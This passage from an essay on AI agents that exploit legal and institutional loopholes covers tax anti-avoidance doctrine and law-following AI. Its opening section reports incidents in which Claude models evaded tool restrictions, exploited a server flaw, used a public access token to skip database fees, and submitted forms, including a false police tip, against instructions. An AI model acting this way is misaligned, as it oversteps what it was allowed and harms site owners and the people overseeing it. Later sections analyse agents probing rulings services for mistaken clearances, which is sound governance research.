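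Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports a larger group of cases, of four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

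When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the server and used the flaw to run its calculations there. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 needed figures from a state agency that charged for access to its database. The agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and the model used one to query the database without paying. The second case looks like a loophole because the system granted access in a way that defeated the purpose of the fee.

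Other cases were plain mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen pages. Its instructions for that task prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. This omission resembles a gap in a contract, but according to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic's view is that the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

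Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House used harsher language, referring to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Both statements can be right, since Anthropic's is about how serious the acts were and the White House's is about whether they were permitted, but they show how much the label on an act can depend on who applies it.

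The police tip arrived on July 18, but Anthropic did not discover it until ten weeks later, on September 28, while reviewing records of its models' activity. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company had started this review in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Nothing in these accounts shows that an expectation of slow detection influenced the models' actions.

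Anthropic says some training environments may have led models to believe that finding loopholes or avoiding restrictions would earn a reward, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. This account fits the habit explanation that Gui gave for cheating on programming tasks. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or repairing environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. The cases come from a search for bad behaviour, so they don't show how often models stop when they should.

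### Whether prediction is the cause

None of these studies or incidents isolates label prediction as the cause of loophole-seeking. In the tax study, models forecast legal treatment but had no stake in the result. The legal puzzles test whether models can find flaws when asked. *LegalSim* rewards its trained player for burdening the opponent. The field reports describe what agents did but provide little evidence of what the agents expected to happen.

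SocioHack comes closest, because a plan that breaks a patch loses its whole reward. Even there, the model may not have been forecasting anything. Liu and colleagues showed it pairs of plans written for the same prompt, one that had scored points and one that had not, and asked which would score higher. It was right in 53.7% of 882 attempts, barely better than chance, and tended to choose whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the model's strategies target the rules and not quirks of the simulator. The result also suggests that training can select successful loopholes without giving the model an explicit forecast of the score. But the test covered only points, so it doesn't show whether the model could predict the label, which is whether a plan breaks a patch.

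An experiment on label prediction would need an institution whose mistakes the researchers control. They could invent a set of rules, so that no model could have learned the loopholes in training, and write ten wrongful plans that are equally profitable and more profitable than any lawful plan. The institution would clear two of them by mistake and punish the other eight. Some copies of a model would receive accurate forecasts of the labels, some the same forecasts shuffled among the plans, and some no forecasts. Everything else would stay the same.

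A model that ignored the forecasts would pick one of the two cleared plans in about 20% of its wrongful choices, while a label-predicting agent with accurate forecasts would do so nearly every time. The researchers could change which two plans the institution clears by mistake. If the model switched to the new pair, its choices would depend on prediction, but if it kept choosing the old pair, habit would be the better explanation. Varying the chance of inspection while keeping the labels fixed would show whether the model was responding to the verdict or to the likely penalty.

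Testing the effect of training would require comparing two copies of a model trained for the same goal. One copy would lose its reward whenever the institution condemned its plan, while the other would keep its reward regardless. Both copies would then predict the institution's labels for plans that neither had seen. If the penalized copy became better at predicting labels and also moved towards wrongful plans that the institution clears, that would be direct evidence for the process that SocioHack only suggests.

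## How institutions can respond

### Patching the rule

Institutions usually respond to a loophole by amending the rule that allowed it. A label-predicting agent then expects a penalty for one kind of plan, but its other forecasts stay the same, so it switches to the next most profitable plan that it expects the institution to clear. In SocioHack, later plans often relied on the same weakness as the ones the patches had banned. A patch lasts longer if it removes the source of the profit. For example, landlords who are stopped from registering each staircase as a building can try registering each floor, but they gain nothing from any form of registration if the city counts every flat under one roof.

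Institutions also have to close loopholes quickly, and the haste can make the fix invalid. *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), a decision by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerns a gap in a 2017 tax law. The law taxed American companies each year on most earnings of the foreign subsidiaries they controlled, but only if the subsidiary still had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. In June 2018 Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, began planning Project Soy to use this gap. The first three steps, all among related companies, gave a Belgian subsidiary $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth, Liberty Global's group sold its stake in the subsidiary to its British parent before the year ended, so the paper earnings escaped tax. The earnings also allowed the company to treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend,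 which it could deduct.

Liberty Global's advisers correctly warned executives that the Treasury could close the gap with a regulation, and that a regulation issued by the end of June 2019 could apply from the start of 2018. The Treasury issued one just before the deadline, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but skipped the usual public notice and comment. Liberty Global paid the tax and then sued for a refund of almost $110 million. A court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had skipped that step, but the company lost its case on another ground.

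### Rules and standards

A rule settles what is forbidden before people act, while a standard leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the conduct afterwards. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more for people to interpret and for judges to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because finding out what it requires costs them less.

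Suppose a detailed rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard, but saves $2,000 for each person who needs legal advice on how to comply. The rule is cheaper overall if more than 500 people need that advice. AI could make the advice cheaper, which would strengthen the case for standards. But AI could also produce thousands of unusual plans that each need a separate judgment, which would make standards more expensive for courts to apply.

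A standard can remove the benefit of changing only the form of an arrangement. If the city required "fire protection adequate for the number of residents" instead of sprinklers in buildings with more than ten flats, the landlord would gain nothing by registering the staircases separately. An agent would have to predict what an inspector would think adequate.

The economic substance doctrine, on which Liberty Global lost, is a standard of this kind. American courts developed it after the Supreme Court upheld Learned Hand's ruling in 1935, and Congress added it to the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the effect on federal income tax. The taxpayer must also have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

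Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps of Project Soy failed both parts of the test. It argued that the doctrine was not relevant because it had complied with the code and used ordinary steps such as forming a corporation. The court rejected this argument two to one in April 2026. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. It also judged the steps as a single transaction, reasoning that advisers could otherwise protect any scheme by including an ordinary step.

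The government did not dispute that Liberty Global's plan complied mechanically with the tax code. The company had therefore correctly predicted how the plan would be treated formally, but it also needed to predict how judges would understand Congress's purpose.

An agent can fake evidence of purpose more easily than a change in economic position, which usually requires taking a real risk or giving something up. Davis Polk advises clients to record their business reasons for a transaction at the time they make it. That is sensible advice for an honest company, but an agent could write convincing business reasons for every plan it considers. Courts that want to guard against this should give more weight to how a transaction changed the company's economic position than to the company's written reasons for it.

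### General anti-avoidance rules

Some countries apply a purpose test across their tax law through a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR. Canada's GAAR applies when a transaction done mainly to avoid tax produces a tax benefit and the result abuses the provisions involved.

Deans Knight, a Canadian company, had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Decision deals with Income Tax Act provision*. Canadian law restricts the use of such losses after somebody acquires control of a company, so that investors can't buy a failed business for its tax losses. Deans Knight arranged a deal that had much the same effect without a formal change of control. The Supreme Court of Canada (2023) held that the deal was abusive under the general anti-avoidance rule because it frustrated the purpose of the restriction. By then Parliament had added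 a specific provision against such deals, as EY notes, but the general rule could apply to a deal made before that provision existed.

The ruling gives forecasters some guidance. According to York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023), the GAAR will probably apply when a taxpayer achieves the functional equivalent of a result that a provision aims to prevent. The court accepted that any general rule creates some uncertainty but thought the structured test provided reasonable certainty. Deans Knight's lawyer said taxpayers now faced "a mountain of uncertainty".

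Before that decision, Canada's tax authority had raised the GAAR more than 1,300 times and lost only 24 cases, according to Bloomberg Law. This suggests the authority did not often use the rule recklessly. But many disputes never reach a court, and the figures don't include lawful deals that people abandoned.

Britain considered this drawback before adopting its own rule. Hansard (2011) records that the government wanted defences that would reduce the need to legislate immediately whenever a new avoidance risk appeared. Graham Aaronson, the barrister it asked to study the question, warned that a broad rule carried a "real risk of undermining" responsible tax planning. Tax Journal reported that he recommended a narrow rule against abusive schemes, which would leave ordinary planning alone and need no system of advance approval.

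The British government chose to test whether anyone could reasonably regard the taxpayer's conduct as reasonable. The law firm Macfarlanes objected in *The GAAR* (2012) that a test based on reasonableness instead of artificiality would make normal tax planning uncertain and Britain less attractive to investors. These are predictions from a firm whose clients wanted certainty.

### Taking back the gain

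An institution can also label conduct later and make the agent repay what it earned in the meantime. This changes what the agent needs to predict, because it can no longer rely on a favourable label that lasts only until the next ruling. But repayment alone is a weak deterrent, as the earlier 24-month example showed.

American tax law penalises taxpayers who lose under the economic substance doctrine. They owe the tax plus 40% of it, or 20% if they disclosed the transaction. Liability is strict, meaning that good faith is no defence. If the tax authority is certain to examine the return, an undisclosed scheme has a positive expected value as long as the chance of losing is below 1/1.4, or 71%. For a disclosed scheme, the threshold is 1/1.2, or 83%. These penalties are therefore too small to deter an agent that thinks it has an even chance of winning.

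The discount for disclosure is meant to help the authorities find schemes. Suppose disclosure guarantees an examination, while an undisclosed scheme has a probability *a* of one. If the chance of losing after an examination is the same in both cases, disclosure is cheaper only if:

1.2 < 1.4 × a

The agent will disclose only if it already thinks the chance of an examination is above 86%. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court held that a taxpayer must disclose when filing the return to get the lower rate, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025). An agent therefore can't wait until an examination begins to disclose and still get the lower rate.

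Late labels can be unfair to people who could not have foreseen them. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an American advocacy group, argued in a court brief that the doctrine needs clear limits to protect fair notice and the separation of powers. Taking back a gain is easier to defend than punishing somebody under a new rule, because it leaves the person roughly where they would have been if they had complied. This justification is weaker if the person has already spent the money on a useful project.

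### What uncertainty deters

Uncertainty about a verdict can discourage plans near the edge of what the law allows, but it can also encourage violations. Suppose one plan is just inside a clear rule and another is just outside it. The agent expects no penalty for the first and is certain of a penalty of 300 for the second. If a vague standard replaces the rule, the chance of a penalty might become 50% for both plans. The expected penalty would then rise from 0 to 150 for the first plan and fall from 300 to 150 for the second.

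| Gain from each plan | Clear rule | Vague standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Only the lawful plan is profitable | Neither plan is profitable |
| 200 | Only the lawful plan is profitable | Both plans are profitable |

At a gain of 100, the vague standard stops a lawful plan and prevents no violation, because the clear rule already deterred the unlawful one. At a gain of 200, the vague standard makes the violation worthwhile. Vagueness helps only with plans that a clear rule would wrongly permit. Institutions should use vague standards where such plans are common and keep clear rules elsewhere.

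A small company may also give up a lawful plan because, unlike a large one, it can't afford to lose a dispute over it. Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) reports that observers expect the tax authority to use the doctrine more aggressively. This could deter more schemes but also make cautious taxpayers give up deductions that Congress intended them to have.

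### The conflict with predictability

People need to know in advance what the law forbids, but a label-predicting agent uses that same knowledge to find what the law wrongly permits. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that anti-avoidance doctrines can seem at odds with an objective, rule-based tax system. The majority in *Liberty Global* quoted a congressional report for the opposing point that no strictly rule-based system can prescribe the right result for every transaction somebody might devise.

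Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the majority had given the government "a blank check" to attack transactions it disliked. Congress often wants taxpayers to choose something for its tax effect. For example, it offers credits for clean energy, and it lets many businesses choose their tax classification, which makes taxes easier to administer. Eid would apply the doctrine only if the tax provision itself depends on economic reality or on the taxpayer's motive. Under her test, the doctrine could apply to a deduction for a "loss", which requires a real loss, but not to a choice of classification, which requires no business reason.

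Eid's approach would give taxpayers more certainty, but it would also let an agent assemble a scheme from provisions that do not depend on economic reality. Project Soy shows that such a scheme can produce billions of dollars in deductions. The majority's approach is better at stopping these schemes, but it gives little guidance about where ordinary tax planning ends. In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, although three of its twelve active judges wanted to. The Tax Court requires a separate decision on whether the doctrine is relevant.

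Predictability also affects whether people enforce norms. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell note that the features Hadfield and Weingast require of a classification institution closely match those that Lon Fuller and other legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. If an institution made its labels vague to confuse agents that predict them, honest members would be less sure when to criticize someone or refuse to do business with them. The group could then no longer coordinate, and some wrongdoers would escape punishment.

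Part of the conflict comes from treating two uses of a forecast as one. An honest shopkeeper uses it to learn whether a particular plan is allowed, while a label-predicting agent uses it to find which of 1,000 plans the institution will clear by mistake. The rule of law requires a reliable answer for the shopkeeper, not a list of the institution's mistakes. A legislature can give clear permission for ordinary conduct and apply a purpose test to unusual plans. Aaronson's proposal did roughly this, though the law firm CMS pointed out that it left uncertain how planning between the ordinary and the abusive would be treated. The permission also has to apply to whole plans rather than individual steps, or an agent will build a scheme out of permitted steps.

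### If the agent can predict the judge

One objection to using a standard is that a good enough forecaster can predict judgments about purpose as well as judgments about form, so the standard only replaces gaps in the rules with errors by the judge.

The objection is right that a standard doesn't change what the agent wants. But there may be fewer openings left. Suppose a literal rule would clear 20 wrongful plans, while a judge who looks at purpose would clear only 3 of them. Suppose also that each plan's extra profit over the best lawful plan is equally likely to be any amount up to $100,000. The expected profit from the best of *k* such plans is:

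$100,000 × k / (k + 1)

The agent's expected extra profit is about $95,000 with 20 plans and $75,000 with 3. Compared with the literal rule, the judge closes 85% of the loopholes but reduces that profit by only about a fifth. Even one remaining loophole would be worth $50,000 on average.

The outcome also depends on whether the agent can predict the judge's errors. If every judge trusts a well-written statement of business purpose, an agent can supply one and expect no penalty, so raising the penalty has no effect. If two-thirds of judges would condemn a plan and the court assigns one at random, an agent that understands the judges perfectly still has a two-thirds chance of losing. An institution could deter that plan by taking more than 1.5 times the gain. Random assignment therefore helps against individual judges' mistakes, but not against mistakes they all share. It also makes the result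 less certain for honest people, so an appeal court should still settle questions on which judges regularly disagree.

The tax experiments described earlier suggest that models from 2024 and 2025 were not reliable forecasters of this kind, but better models could be.

### Faster rulings

A quick ruling shortens the period in which an agent can profit from conduct that nobody has labelled. In the earlier example of a practice that earns $1 million a month, a ruling on future conduct after one month instead of 24 would cut the gain from $24 million to $1 million. Tax authorities already offer advance rulings in some areas, usually for a fee and based on the facts the taxpayer supplies.

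Model Specification Institutions would extend this to everyday decisions by agents. In one example from Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, a retailers' trade association sets a standard that members' agents must not give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers. An official then urges a retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The agent can work out from the standard that this is unacceptable. If the complaint is instead that the supplier used unfair labour practices, the agent can ask the association's service for a judgment.

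A label-predicting agent could use the same service to test excuses. It could ask whether it may drop the supplier for slow deliveries, then for poor packaging, and use whichever reason the service accepts. It could look up the label instead of predicting it. Suppose the service wrongly clears one in 1,000 descriptions of wrongful plans, and its errors are independent. An agent would need about 1,000 questions on average to find a mistake, and software could ask that many in minutes.

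A fee of $20 a question would raise the expected cost of that search to $20,000, while someone with one honest question would pay $20. The fee would deter a scheme worth $10,000 but not one worth $1 million. The service could charge more for each similar question, but an operator could then spread the questions among many agents. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also propose registries and certificates that establish agents' identities, which could link the questions to one operator. The service could also send repeated variations of a question to a human jury.

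The proposal to publish example judgments and reward models, which score how well conduct meets the standard, is harder to protect against agents looking for loopholes. Publishing these would help developers train agents to meet the standard. But an agent with its own copy of a reward model can test many plans without paying a fee or leaving a record. An institution could publish enough examples to explain the standard without releasing the model it uses to make decisions. Developers would then have less to train on, and the public would find it harder to check the institution's work.

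### Testing rules before they take effect

Lawmakers can use the same kind of search to find gaps in a draft. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) describes a planned system, Shelter Check, that would let Congress, courts, researchers and the tax authority find tax strategies before accountants and lawyers do. Liu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to stress-test a rule before it takes effect, with human experts checking every loophole the model proposes. Models did badly when Sadler and Sherburn gave them puzzles resembling this job, with a prompt that asked them to review legislation for Australia's parliamentary drafting office.

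*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) demonstrated a prototype that could expose a loophole in one advanced example, and proposes that public bodies or outside groups use such a system to evaluate every new law. The main obstacle was translating legal text into formal rules that a program could search. Even the larger language models tested did not do this well enough. People can also look for loopholes themselves, as in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which sets out strategies that firms might use to get around the European Union's AI Act.

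An incomplete audit can still be useful. Suppose a draft contains ten loopholes and a model has an independent 61% chance of finding each one, which is about the average recall in SocioHack's historical environments. The model would miss about four on average and have less than a 1% chance of finding all ten. But firms using the same model would probably struggle to find those four too. That protection weakens when a better model appears, so lawmakers would have to repeat the audit while the law is in force.

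The audit also produces a list of loopholes, which firms would want to see. Lawmakers could keep the list confidential until they amend the draft, but this would conflict with evaluating laws in public. They would also have to leave some loopholes open, because a patch for every unlikely scheme would make the law harder for ordinary people to follow.

### Whether law can keep pace

Liberty Global completed Project Soy about six months after it began looking for a gap. The dispute lasted until at least August 2026, more than seven years later. Agents could shorten those six months to days, but courts would still need time to hear evidence and arguments. Companies can also plan in private, while legislatures usually publish their drafts.

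Governments have advantages too. They decide when a rule takes effect, so they can spend months testing it first. They can also use AI themselves. Kolt cites reports that the United Arab Emirates has begun using it to write laws and that the Trump administration plans to use it to draft regulations. If governments get access to a new model before private companies do, they can search for loopholes first. This helps only if officials can act on what they find before the model is widely available.

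A government can also require permission before anyone acts. Conduct that nobody has considered then has an adverse label by default, so an agent can no longer profit from it while waiting for a ruling. The agent may still deceive the licensing office or exploit its mistakes, but it has to describe its plan first. Useful new projects also have to wait. Requiring permission can be reasonable for a few dangerous activities if there are enough officials to review each application, but it would be unworkable for every shop that uses an agent to choose suppliers or set prices.

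## Whether accepting a norm closes the openings

The responses described so far change what a label-predicting agent expects to happen to it. A developer could instead give the agent a motive to follow a norm even when it expects no penalty for breaking it. Many people have this motive, and Hart built much of his theory of law around it.

### Hart's case against the bad man

Hart called the motive the internal point of view. Someone who takes this view treats a rule as a standard for judging conduct, including their own. Hart contrasted such a person with an observer who watches a road junction and learns that cars usually stop when the light turns red. The observer can predict the traffic well, but the drivers see a red light as a reason to stop, and if one of them drives through it, the others have grounds to criticize him.

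Holmes's bad man is like the observer, except that he has something to lose. Hart didn't deny that such people exist, but he objected to theories that describe everyone's relation to law this way, because prediction leaves out how most people use rules. If "he has a duty to report for military service" meant only that the man will probably suffer if he stays at home, it would be a contradiction to add that he has bribed the police and they will never arrest him, but it isn't. A judge who sentences the man also treats his breach as the reason for the sentence, not as a sign that a sentence is likely.

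Accepting a rule in Hart's sense doesn't require approving of it morally. A judge may think a tax unfair and still apply it, because she accepts that judges must apply what the legislature enacts. Hart also thought that a legal system could survive if its ordinary citizens were bad men who obeyed only out of fear, as long as its officials, including judges, accepted the rules for making and applying law.

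### Building the attitude into a machine

Kolt argues that an AI agent taking the internal point of view would comply with the law even when it faced no sanction, and might respect the spirit of a law as well as its letter. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build such an agent, since developers already struggle to make agents follow instructions reliably.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, set aside what goes on inside the machine. They argue that developers can design an agent to act like someone who believes law imposes obligations. The agent would be loyal to its principal, the person or organization it works for, but would refuse to break the law on the principal's behalf. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only to keep its principal out of trouble. A henchman may be worse than Holmes's bad man, who breaks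 a contract and pays the damages. They compare it to a "very bad man", who also obstructs attempts to make him pay.

They don't expect agents to follow the law by default. Current training methods can't guarantee that an agent will do what its principal intends, so even an honest principal's agent may break the law. An agent that reliably did what its principal wanted would still break the law for a dishonest principal. They worry most about governments, because human officials can refuse unlawful orders and have reason to fear prosecution, while an agent that does whatever its principal wants has no prison sentence to fear.

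O'Keefe and colleagues would require obedience to a broad set of laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law, and they leave open which others to include. Obeying every law may be too burdensome, but requiring obedience to only some leaves a gap. An agent could accept the law against fraud and still be a label-predicting agent towards a licensing rule or a trade custom, treating a breach only as a predicted penalty.

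*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider field with a similar aim. Some researchers try to make agents obey the rules that would apply to a human who did the same thing, whether or not those rules formally apply to machines. Others borrow methods of legal interpretation for cases the rules don't settle, or use legal relationships, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, as models for how an agent should treat its user. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", to which developers should add other safeguards, and say it does not replace liability for the people responsible for an agent.

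### Normative compliance and its measure

Normative compliance extends the same idea from law to all of a community's norms. The paper that pairs it with normative competence traces it to Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial and well-informed spectator would see it. A moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, not just being blamed. A shopkeeper who overcharges a customer and gets away with it deserves blame but escapes it. An honest shopkeeper whose neighbours wrongly accuse him of overcharging is blamed without deserving it. A label-predicting agent would worry only about being in the honest shopkeeper's position, because the accusation costs him business.

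The same researchers measure normative compliance by "sanction regret", which is the number of sanctionable actions an agent takes in excess of the equilibrium policy, the pattern of conduct that the community's norms sustain. Let C be 1 if the community classifies an action as a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The expected number of violations under a policy π is:

V(π) = E[C(s₀, a₀) + γC(s₁, a₁) + γ²C(s₂, a₂) + …]

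Here sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later violations less weight. Then:

sanction regret = V(agent's policy) − V(equilibrium policy)

The formula doesn't depend on whether anybody punished the action. Take the earlier violation that was worth 100 to the agent and carried a 0.2 chance of a 300 sanction. A perfectly informed agent that meets this opportunity 50 times violates every time. On average, it receives ten sanctions and still gains 2,000 overall, so its normative competence is flawless. If the equilibrium policy never violates and γ is 1, the agent's sanction regret is 50.

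If the equilibrium policy includes some speeding, the measure assigns no regret to an agent that speeds the same amount. It also counts a late payment and a poisoned river as one violation each. Calculating it requires knowing about every violation, including those the community missed. Researchers can arrange this in a simulation, but a regulator could do it for agents in use only if it already detected every violation.

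### Violations that nobody will detect

Accepting a norm matters most when conduct will go undetected. A restaurant's label-predicting agent keeps used oil out of the storm drain only because an inspector might come. On a night when it knows no inspector will come, it has no reason to keep the oil out, whereas an agent that accepts the rule still has one.

How far this closes the gap depends on the strength of the motive. Suppose the agent treats any violation as a cost w to itself, on top of the expected sanction. With a gain of g, a chance of detection p and a sanction f, it violates if:

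g > w + p × f

With an expected sanction of 60 and w at 50, the agent's limit is 110, so it passes up a violation worth 100. If it learns that no inspector is coming, the limit falls to 50 and it commits the violation. On its own, a weak attachment to the norm deters only small violations.

An absolute refusal to break the law would close the gap, as in Alcaraz's strict ranking of aims, where no reward can make up for a violation. But an agent is rarely certain what the law requires, and one that refused every plan with any chance of being unlawful would do almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should probably sometimes be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful. They point out that it can be hard to predict how a law will apply, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

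An agent that has to judge doubtful cases will make mistakes, and its search for profit will select the plans it wrongly accepts. Suppose it sincerely rejects every plan it judges wrongful but misjudges 1% of wrongful plans, independently of one another. If it considers 100 wrongful plans that are all more profitable than any lawful one, there is a 63% chance that it misjudges at least one. It will then choose a wrongful plan, because it picks the most profitable plan it has not rejected. The same calculation applies to an institution's errors, although this agent does not want to break the norm.

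Acceptance of a norm therefore has to guide an agent's search for profitable plans as well as serve as a final check on the plans it finds. An agent that accepts a norm should not look for plans that profit by getting around it. If a plan near the edge of the law looks unusually profitable, the agent should first suspect its own judgment.

When an agent that accepts a norm discovers that its plan was wrongful, it has a reason to stop and put things right, even if nobody else has noticed. An agent that only predicts labels learns from the same unnoticed mistake that the plan is safe to repeat.

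### Letter and purpose

Accepting a rule doesn't settle what the rule means. The landlord who registered each staircase as a separate building might sincerely accept the sprinkler rule as a rule about registered buildings. He might even criticize a neighbour who left sprinklers out of a registered building with eleven flats, while his own tenants still had none.

Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the choices designers must make. A textualist agent would follow the ordinary meaning of a rule's words, and a purposivist agent would follow the rule's purpose. Both can accept the rule completely. A sincere textualist agent might have approved Project Soy, Liberty Global's tax plan, because it complied mechanically with the tax code. Accepting a norm therefore helps with misclassified conduct only if the agent follows the norm's purpose.

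To do that, an agent needs some idea of why the norm exists. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of giving values to AI systems don't supply one. A preference ranking records which outcomes someone prefers but not why. Values written as plain text leave the model to work out how they fit together. The paper warns that agents built either way could damage norms, and that future trading programs might obey the letter of financial regulations while violating their spirit.

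One approach Edelman and colleagues discuss is contractualist reasoning, in which an agent simulates which norms the affected people would agree to, for example through an imagined bargain. A landlord's agent would have to ask whether the tenants could agree to a reading under which a second staircase makes sprinklers unnecessary, and they plainly couldn't. Edelman and colleagues describe this family of methods as still mostly theoretical, so it is too early to say whether it would keep an agent under pressure to make money from seeking loopholes.

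Their own example shows that appealing to a rule's purpose can loosen the rule as well as tighten it. An automated moderator that rigidly enforces a ban on slurs will ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. A moderator that understood the ban's purpose would let them use the word. But an agent that can appeal to purpose to justify exceptions can also use it to justify exceptions that merely suit the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues say people need some way to distinguish an agent's good-faith reading of the law from a rationalization. They also warn that an agent relying on its own judgment might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions".

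A partial safeguard is to let the agent act on its own reading of a rule's purpose only when it refuses plans that the letter of the rule allows. It would need a person's approval before doing anything that the letter forbids. Such an agent would sometimes be too cautious and might refuse to claim a tax credit that the legislature wanted people to claim. That mistake is easier to correct than a self-serving exception, because a principal who loses a legitimate credit has good reason to complain.

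### Where no rule exists yet

An agent can't accept a rule that nobody has made. The German households could have accepted every word of the criminal code, as the court read it, and still tapped the power lines. Two pricing agents could also accept all of competition law and still keep prices high without an agreement. Kolt describes a larger version of this problem, in which very capable agents comply with every existing law but rapidly make vast numbers of decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together.

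Accepting related norms narrows the opening. A household that accepts a norm against taking what other people pay for wouldn't tap the lines, whatever the court said about assets. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could extend existing norms to new cases as judges do, such as by drawing analogies to earlier decisions or appealing to general principles of fairness. But these methods can give different results. German courts, for example, approached electricity differently from English and American courts, and an agent could sincerely follow either approach.

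It matters more whether the agent accepts the institution's authority to decide. If a court is preparing to rule on the practice that earns $1 million a month, a label-predicting agent would try to delay the ruling, but an agent that accepts the court's right to settle the question has no reason to delay it and good reason to be open about what it is doing. It might also ask for guidance, as the law sometimes requires of human agents who are unsure what their principal wants. But a principal who profits from the practice is the wrong person to ask about its effect on others, so the question should sometimes go to a regulator.

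None of this tells the agent whether to carry on in the meantime, as it sometimes should.

### Predicting an ideal judge

A developer could also have the agent predict the verdict of a fully informed and impartial judge instead of the actual institution's. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a proposal of this kind, in which an agent acts on its forecast of how a court would rule. The forecast may not rely on the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence, lying under oath or persuading the president to grant a pardon. American federal courts already make similar forecasts. When they have to apply state law and the state courts' decisions are inconclusive, they predict how the state's highest court would rule, but they could not properly base that prediction on a judge's willingness to take bribes.

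This changes the forecast most where someone has concealed the facts. The inspector will approve the building with two flats behind a false wall, but a judge who knows about the wall will not. It changes the forecast less where an institution knows the facts and misreads its own rule, because an impartial judge can also read a rule too literally. Where the law is unsettled, the forecast may stay near 50%.

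The approach also has practical problems. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many of the rules that bind the executive branch will probably never come before a court, so it is unclear what the agent should predict. And if every agent followed the courts' latest rulings, a single trial judge could change the conduct of all of them at once. They suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from across the country.

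A more basic difficulty is that an ideal judge doesn't penalize anyone. A label-predicting agent may know that such a judge would condemn its plan, but if the real institution will clear the plan, the ideal verdict has no consequences for the agent. Predicting that verdict could even help the agent exploit loopholes. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the two verdicts differ on the 5 that the institution clears by mistake. A lawmaker could use this comparison to repair the rule, but the agent could use it to see which clearances somebody might later reverse, and so which plans to carry out quickly.

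The developer therefore has to add something that makes the ideal verdict binding on the agent's choices, and that addition is normative compliance under another name. The agent learns what the norm requires by predicting the verdict, but its reason to comply comes from the addition. Smith's moral person both imagines the spectator's judgment and wants to deserve a good one.

The second part is easy to lose when Smith's idea is translated into software. The proposal for a digital impartial spectator that accompanies normative competence has agents predict how the appropriate institutions would classify an action, predict how likely punishment is, and adjust their behaviour to the risk. An agent that did only these things would be a label-predicting agent. The separate requirement of normative compliance has to supply the missing part.

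### The case for designing for the bad man

Some legal scholars would rather build machines that respond to sanctions. In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) argues that profit-maximizing firms will design robots around predicted legal liability more than around right and wrong. Casey invokes Holmes's bad man and thinks discussions of machine morality have neglected these incentives. Kolt counts a later article by Casey and the legal scholar Mark Lemley among the optimistic accounts of this approach, but also cites it when doubting that sanctions would deter machines whose motives differ from ours.

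Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, defend the approach in more detail. Their *machina economicissima* is an agent that cares only about its user's interests and treats every sanction as a price. In their example, an automated trader can earn 10 units by manipulating a market or 2 by trading honestly. The authorities detect manipulation 20% of the time, and detection costs the trader 2 units of reputation. Manipulation is then worth 9.6 on average. With a sanction of 100, its value becomes:

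0.2 × (10 − 2 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

The trader now trades honestly. Nerantzi and Sartor point out that familiar objections to Becker's theory don't apply to such a machine. Critics object that people often misjudge risks and that punishing them purely to deter crime treats them as mere instruments, but the machine maximizes expected utility by design and has no moral rights. It is also simpler to build than a machine that accepts legal rules, because the calculation that finds profit also handles compliance. A rule-accepting machine needs another component to override that calculation.

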